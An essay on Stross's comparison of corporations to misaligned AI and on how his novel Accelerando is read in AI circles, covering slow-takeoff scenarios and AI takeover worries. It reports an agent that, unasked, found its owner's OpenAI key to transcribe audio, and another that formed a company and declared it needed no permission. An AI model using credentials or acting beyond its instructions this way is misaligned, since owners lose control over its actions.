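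Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a toy model to show why more people don't help much with such tasks. Suppose each person suggests one idea, the ideas have an average score of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best. The best idea averages about 131 with ten people, about 150 with a hundred, and about 165 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Real gains would be smaller, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognize the best one. Miles gives the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, so a committee of experts would probably have rejected it, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

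A company also cannot react faster than its people. Miles compared a company's work to sending a disk by post, which can deliver a huge amount of data but takes days to deliver the first bit. This slowness is partly why governments can control companies at all.

Facebook easily passes the airliner test, since by 2017 it was choosing what to show two billion people, which no individual could have done. It does less well on judgement, because even after its researchers worked out what the new ranking was doing, the company as a whole acted as if it knew less than they did. Stross's argument doesn't depend on companies having good judgement, since he claimed only that they were powerful and badly aimed.

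### Whether its harms are a guide to those of machines

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar comparison on 18 December 2017, shortly before Stross spoke in Leipzig, and Boing Boing (2017) linked the two in its report of the talk. Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, replied that technology companies already behave this way, growing as fast as they can and destroying their competitors. He thought technologists who fear superintelligent AI had created "a devil in their own image". He also wondered why a machine clever enough to conquer the world never considers whether that is a good idea. He called the ability to ask such questions insight, and thought corporations lack it because markets don't reward the people in charge for using it.

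The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superhuman machines could have similar goals, but didn't see how this made the machines less likely. He noted that stars resemble fusion power plants, yet nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build such a plant. He added that Silicon Valley's billionaires got their fear of AI from people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

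Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. They were partly right, but Chiang also wrote that the fears about AI don't "reflect a real threat", and comparing corporations to AI doesn't support that claim. One reader noted that Stross uses the comparison differently, to predict how computer-based AI will behave. Stross did dismiss the singularity in the same talk, but for a separate reason, its resemblance to a religion.

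However well Facebook predicts what machines will do, it clearly shows one kind of failure. The company used things it could measure, such as comments and shares, to stand for something people value, and the measures stopped matching it. Slate Star Codex argues that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it consists of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A paperclip maximiser is in the same position. This also answers Chiang's question about insight, because a machine could understand exactly what its makers would have wanted and still not do it.

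Facebook is a poor guide to how bad the harm could get, because people inside and outside the company could interfere. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to journalists and the authorities. Chiang had written that Facebook didn't sell a version without advertisements because it didn't want to. In November 2023 it began to sell one in the European Union, after regulators and the EU's highest court had restricted its use of personal data for advertising. Arbital makes the general point using tobacco companies, which have behaved terribly but employ only humans, who might object to being turned into paperclips. A commenter on Language Log objects to Farrell and Shalizi on similar grounds, arguing that markets and bureaucracies would end if humanity did, whereas the AI that people fear would not.

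Defenders of the comparison can reply that it concerns goals, not ability. A company doesn't have to think a million times faster than its staff to show what happens when an organization pursues a numerical target. I think the weaknesses of companies make their record more alarming. They are slow, employ people with consciences, and face courts and rivals, yet they still did things that many of their own employees thought were wrong. If so, the comparison supports Musk's fear, which both Stross and Chiang had hoped to deflate. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because competition gives companies their common goal, while engineers give a machine its goals through training. A machine might therefore end up with a goal that is better than revenue, or much stranger.

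### When software does the company's work

These objections all assume that companies consist of people. To keep his comparison simple, Miles set aside companies that use AI, but Stross had already told his Leipzig audience that companies were automating their work very quickly. In 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that he had cut the company's customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers. Stross had said that companies would replace people like this once software became more efficient.

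AI agents weaken the objection about speed, but only for part of the company. They can answer a customer in seconds at any hour, while Benioff and his managers still decide on products and prices no faster than before. The agents weaken the objection about copying more. Benioff said that in 26 years Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers because it didn't have enough people, and that AI agents were now making those calls. A company has to find and train another thousand human callers, but it can run another thousand copies of a program as soon as it has the computers.

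The ability of employees to refuse matters most for safety. Suppose a company orders 4,000 support workers to mislead its customers, and each worker has one chance in a thousand of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 98 percent. If the company gives the same order to 4,000 copies of one model, and they all respond alike, the chance is one in a thousand. Real copies vary a little from one conversation to the next, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. A developer could also train the model to refuse such orders almost every time, which would make it more dependable than employees who are afraid for their jobs. Customers would then depend on the developer's choices instead of on thousands of separate consciences. (Nothing suggests that Salesforce has given any such order.)

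Alexander had already considered automating corporations as well as their workers in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He compared the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources, forever, and admitted that he had probably gone too far. Such a company could still have the goal Stross complained about, without the human slowness and scruples that Stross's critics relied on. It would also no longer need people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is one of the reasons institutions serve people at all. Salesforce was far from this point in 2025, when it still had about 5,000 people in support and its software passed customers on to them if the AI agents couldn't help.

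## How the novels have been read in AI circles

In 2025 a LessWrong member wanted a detailed story of the decades after machines overtake humans, and thought *Accelerando* already told one. The member's post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, consists mostly of the novel's news bulletins, with as much of the characters' plot removed as possible so that they read as a forecast.

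### A worked story of slow takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff this takes years or decades, long enough for companies and governments to react. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a stricter test, that world output must double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent. The test can't be applied to the novel, because Stross measures computing power instead of output. In chapter 3 the number of microprocessors doubles every fourteen months while the economy is on the brink of a recession. His takeoff is slow in the looser sense, though not quite as slow as the poster remembers, since the post puts a decade between chapters and "Troubadour" begins "Three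 years later".

The poster was writing for people who expect a "multipolar d/acc world". In a multipolar world, many powers compete and none can control the rest. The term d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who argued in 2023 that people should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software. If defence stays ahead and the powers balance each other, something like a normal economy can carry on.

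The poster thinks this is unlikely, and complains that people who expect it usually picture only the early years and have no concrete idea of what would end the period in which anybody could release an uncontrolled superintelligence. One proposal is for a very powerful friendly AI to set permanent safeguards, but they tend to dislike such plans. Unless the period ends, the defences have to keep working forever against every new generation of machines, whoever builds them. *Accelerando* has no such AI, yet at the end recognizable humans still live in families and quarrel with their parents, so the poster calls it about as optimistic as a story of this kind can plausibly be.

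The poster doubts even that much, partly because of the missing space probes and partly because of an argument from Robin Hanson. Hanson calls the present a "dream time", when wealth grows faster than population and people can afford to live well. Once somebody owns all the matter within reach, wealth can no longer grow that way, but minds can still copy themselves. If each mind then owns a million times what it needs to keep running, twenty doublings of the population use up the surplus. That takes less than thirteen years if the number of minds doubles every twenty million seconds, as the number of processors does in chapter 4. A mind that makes no copies could keep its fortune if property law held, but nearly all the minds alive by then would be poor. So the Vile Offspring might take over the solar system and still end up with barely enough to live on.

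Stross commented that *Accelerando* was "a lot less optimistic" than the poster thought. Most of humanity is dead by chapter 8, he wrote, and human-style sentience can't really survive the future he had imagined. He described the resimulated people as AI slop, sent in such numbers that they amount to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with requests until it can't serve anyone else. "Slop" fits the book badly, since Amber insists on treating the newcomers as citizens.

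The poster and Stross disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both think humans would probably not survive a takeoff with many competing powers. The poster thinks the novel is kinder than reality would be, while Stross says it was never that kind. His claim that Aineko is the narrator also bears on the post, which relies on that narrator's bulletins. They do disagree about whether any takeoff is coming. If Stross is right about his own ending, the poster can no longer use *Accelerando* to show that a fairly nice multipolar future can be described coherently.

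The poster also asked Stross how people could prepare for the future without reinventing Christianity, which Stross had accused singularitarians of doing. He didn't answer the question, but called himself "something of a skeptic" and described the space opera he had been working on since 2015. It has no singularity or uploading, and TESCREAL turns out to be a pattern for successful evangelical religions among technological civilizations, which fight holy wars.

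### Computing power or an algorithm

One commenter on the post contrasted *Accelerando* with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In Stross's book, people are already uploading their minds before anything incomprehensible happens. The big change comes when machines dismantle the inner planets and computing power jumps by several orders of magnitude. Most of civilization moves into the new computing space, and superintelligence emerges from that population. In Vinge's book, a human expedition explores an ancient alien archive, thinking it is only browsing. It unintentionally revives a malign AI, which waits until it is ready, makes itself superintelligent and kills them all. Superintelligence in this case depended on the algorithm and didn't require dismantling a planet.

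Another commenter added that this AI is unusual even in Vinge's universe. Most of his superintelligences, the Powers, leave lesser minds alone, since those minds live where a Power can't function, and most Powers disappear within a few decades. The one in the archive will sacrifice a great deal to do horrible things to people, while the Vile Offspring only want the atoms.

The contrast matters to anyone who hopes for a warning. Astronomers light-years away could watch a Matrioshka brain being built, and a government that feared one could start by counting factories, but it couldn't count algorithms. Real AI progress has come from both hardware and algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, although growth in computing power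 had contributed more to recent progress. At that rate, four years of better algorithms would let a developer match an old model with a sixty-fourth of the hardware. A limit on chips would therefore cause a delay in either novel's world, but in Vinge's the delay might be very short.

### Manfred's glasses

eamag (2026), in *Accelerando (2005)*, posted a link to the novel's free online text on Hacker News on 16 May 2026. One reader replied that its prophecies were coming true. Manfred, this reader wrote, "basically has the future version of openclaw running in his glasses", and sends out agents to research things or act for him. When he loses the glasses in "Tourist" he doesn't know where he is or why he is there. The reader connected this with what people now call skills atrophy.

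OpenClaw is a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, told a story about it on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*) that could have come from the novel's first chapter. In Marrakesh, he absent-mindedly sent a voice message to an early version that could handle text and pictures, and it answered anyway. Without being told to, the agent had examined the first few bytes of the file, which had no extension, to identify the audio format, and converted it with a program on his machine. It then found his OpenAI key and sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription.

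So the comparison with Manfred's agents is fair, but the one with his helplessness is weaker. Skills atrophy when people stop using them, and there is some evidence that AI causes this. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. But Manfred is helpless because he keeps part of his memory in his glasses and the mugger takes them, not because he has let a skill lapse. Someone whose laptop is stolen today loses files and perhaps an agent but, unlike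 Manfred, still remembers why they came to the city.

cstross was unimpressed by talk of prophecy, since he thought the direction of things had been obvious in the late 1990s. He has a case. In 1994 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", which described software that would learn its user's habits, sort email, schedule meetings and pick out news. Engineers had been trying to build Manfred's assistants for years before Stross wrote about them. His agents and today's can resemble each other because both descend from that work, without anyone at an AI company having opened the novel.

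### Where OpenClaw's lobster came from

The OpenClaw project's own records attribute its lobster mascot to something other than Manfred's uploaded lobsters in Accelerando. Readers of the novel may still suspect a connection, since the project's fans also talk about molting.

Steinberger's first version, in November 2025, was called Warelay, for "WhatsApp relay". It ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and a post on OpenClaw's website calls the name Clawd "a playful pun on 'Claude' with a claw". Steinberger said on the podcast that the mascot was originally a lobster in a TARDIS, the time machine from *Doctor Who*, because he is a big fan of the programme and "just wanted to make it weird". Fortune (2026) also mentions that he is a fan, and on the OpenClaw lore page the lobsters answer the Daleks' "Exterminate!" with "Exfoliate!"

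The programmer Willison (2026) checked the sequence of names against the project's version history, which records the date of every edit. Warelay became CLAWDIS on 3 December 2025, with a lobster beside the name, then Clawdbot in January. Anthropic asked for a change, and the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. The name CLAWDIS supports the TARDIS story because it was recorded before the project was famous. OpenClaw's current *Credits* explains the name OpenClaw as "CLAW + TARDIS", which makes sense only for CLAWDIS. Somebody evidently replaced the old name throughout the documentation.

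None of these accounts mentions Stross. Steinberger told his agent to choose its own name, but on the podcast he broke off before explaining how the lobster came up. He may have read "Lobsters", or the language model may have picked up the association from text about it. But a pun on Claude could also have led to a claw and then to a lobster, so the evidence shows only a resemblance to Stross's story.

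Readers of the novel made the connection themselves. The blogger at Tao of Mac (2026), who counts *Accelerando* among their favourite books, had long enjoyed the gag about digitized lobsters and had owned the domain lobsters.social until a few days earlier. The blogger tried the agent for a couple of days in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates a program from the real one, and disliked the code and the near absence of safeguards. They called it madness to give such an agent full control of a machine and went back to a home-made system.

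### A company called Aineko

ClawBank, a project that provides financial services for AI agents, openly borrows from *Accelerando*. Its agent is called Manfred, and JBizNews reports that the character is partly based on Manfred Macx. In a manifesto, the agent claims to have "liberated uploaded KGB lobsters and gave them jobs". On 1 May 2026 ClawBank announced that Manfred had formed a company in Ohio, Aineko LLC, and obtained a tax number for it without any direct instruction. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, the developer, Justice Conder, believed this was the first time an AI agent had started and finished forming its own company. The agent posted "I am the precedent" and said that it did not need permission to exist.

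The novel plainly influenced the names, the persona and the manifesto. It may also have influenced the agent's behaviour. Asking a language model to play a man who wants to "set the companies free" gives it a strong hint about what to do next, so "without any direct instruction" is less impressive than it sounds. A person was probably also involved in the paperwork, since the IRS has required since 2019 that a private company's application for a tax identification number name a person as the responsible party. It is harder to say whether Conder would have built self-registering companies without Stross, because Shawn Bayern had described a legal route to companies run by software in 2014, and people in the cryptocurrency business have wanted them for years.

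*Accelerando* is an odd book to choose as an advertisement, since self-aware corporations push humanity aside in chapter 6 and the settlers on Saturn make it illegal to form a limited liability company. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that Stross gave up writing such books partly because readers mistook warnings for plans. Stross has made a similar complaint about the technology industry, and Aineko LLC is a real but small example of that mistake.

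Heads of leading AI companies have pointed to another British writer, Iain M. Banks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic discusses Banks's *The Player of Games* in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has praised the Culture novels as a picture of life after human-level AI. Elon Musk's company SpaceX named its landing ships after spaceships in the same series. As with Aineko LLC, the names suggest that someone read and liked the books, but they aren't evidence that the books influenced the design of the rockets.

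Accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster, get their name from Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), not from Stross's *Accelerando*. The critic Benjamin Noys took the word "accelerationism" from Zelazny and popularized it around 2010. Stross's title is the musical instruction to speed up gradually.

### What a story can forecast

The LessWrong poster gave a good reason to trust *Accelerando* as a forecast, which is that Stross wasn't trying to bring about a political result and so had less reason than a campaigner to slant his predictions. But the poster added that Stross was trying to write a good story that humans could follow, "so, it has that bias instead".

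The bias affects what survives, because a novel needs characters whose decisions a reader can understand, and some of them have to last until the final chapter. An author who believes that everyone would die by chapter 6 must stop there, cheat, or do what Stross says he did and make the survivors simulations. The heroes' survival is therefore no evidence about readers' own chances, however many such novels they read.

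Another problem is that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. If a forecast contains twenty independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1 percent. The bulletins contain far more than twenty. Readers on Hacker News noticed the agents, but a fair score also has to include the rest of the first chapter, which is set in the 2010s and has uploaded lobsters, a Microsoft that the courts have broken up and a communist government re-elected in Russia.

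One wrong prediction, that uploading would come before capable AI, affects the whole plot. Franklin hires the lobsters because no available AI is good enough, and uploads go on to play a large part in the succession. In reality, engineers trained capable AI on text long before anybody could upload a lobster. A reader who relied on the novel to prepare for the future would have worried about the civil rights of uploads and been surprised by chatbots.

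Fiction is better at working out what follows from a constraint. Another reader in the Hacker News discussion, juliendorra, praised Stross for showing the consequences of problems such as latency, the delay before a signal arrives, instead of ignoring them. Light is slow compared with a fast mind, so the posthumans crowd around their star and the refugees think they may be safe far from it. Readers can check each step, and anyone who finds a faulty one, as the LessWrong poster did with the missing probes, learns something about the real question as well as the book.

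That method stops working for the posthuman minds themselves. When somebody recommended a podcast about life after advanced AI, the poster replied that it still ended too early, because the post was meant to cover the world thirty years after the turning point, "when things have been REAL crazy". *Accelerando* goes that far, but by then it is following refugees on Saturn, and the poster concedes that Stross deliberately leaves unclear what the Vile Offspring are like inside.
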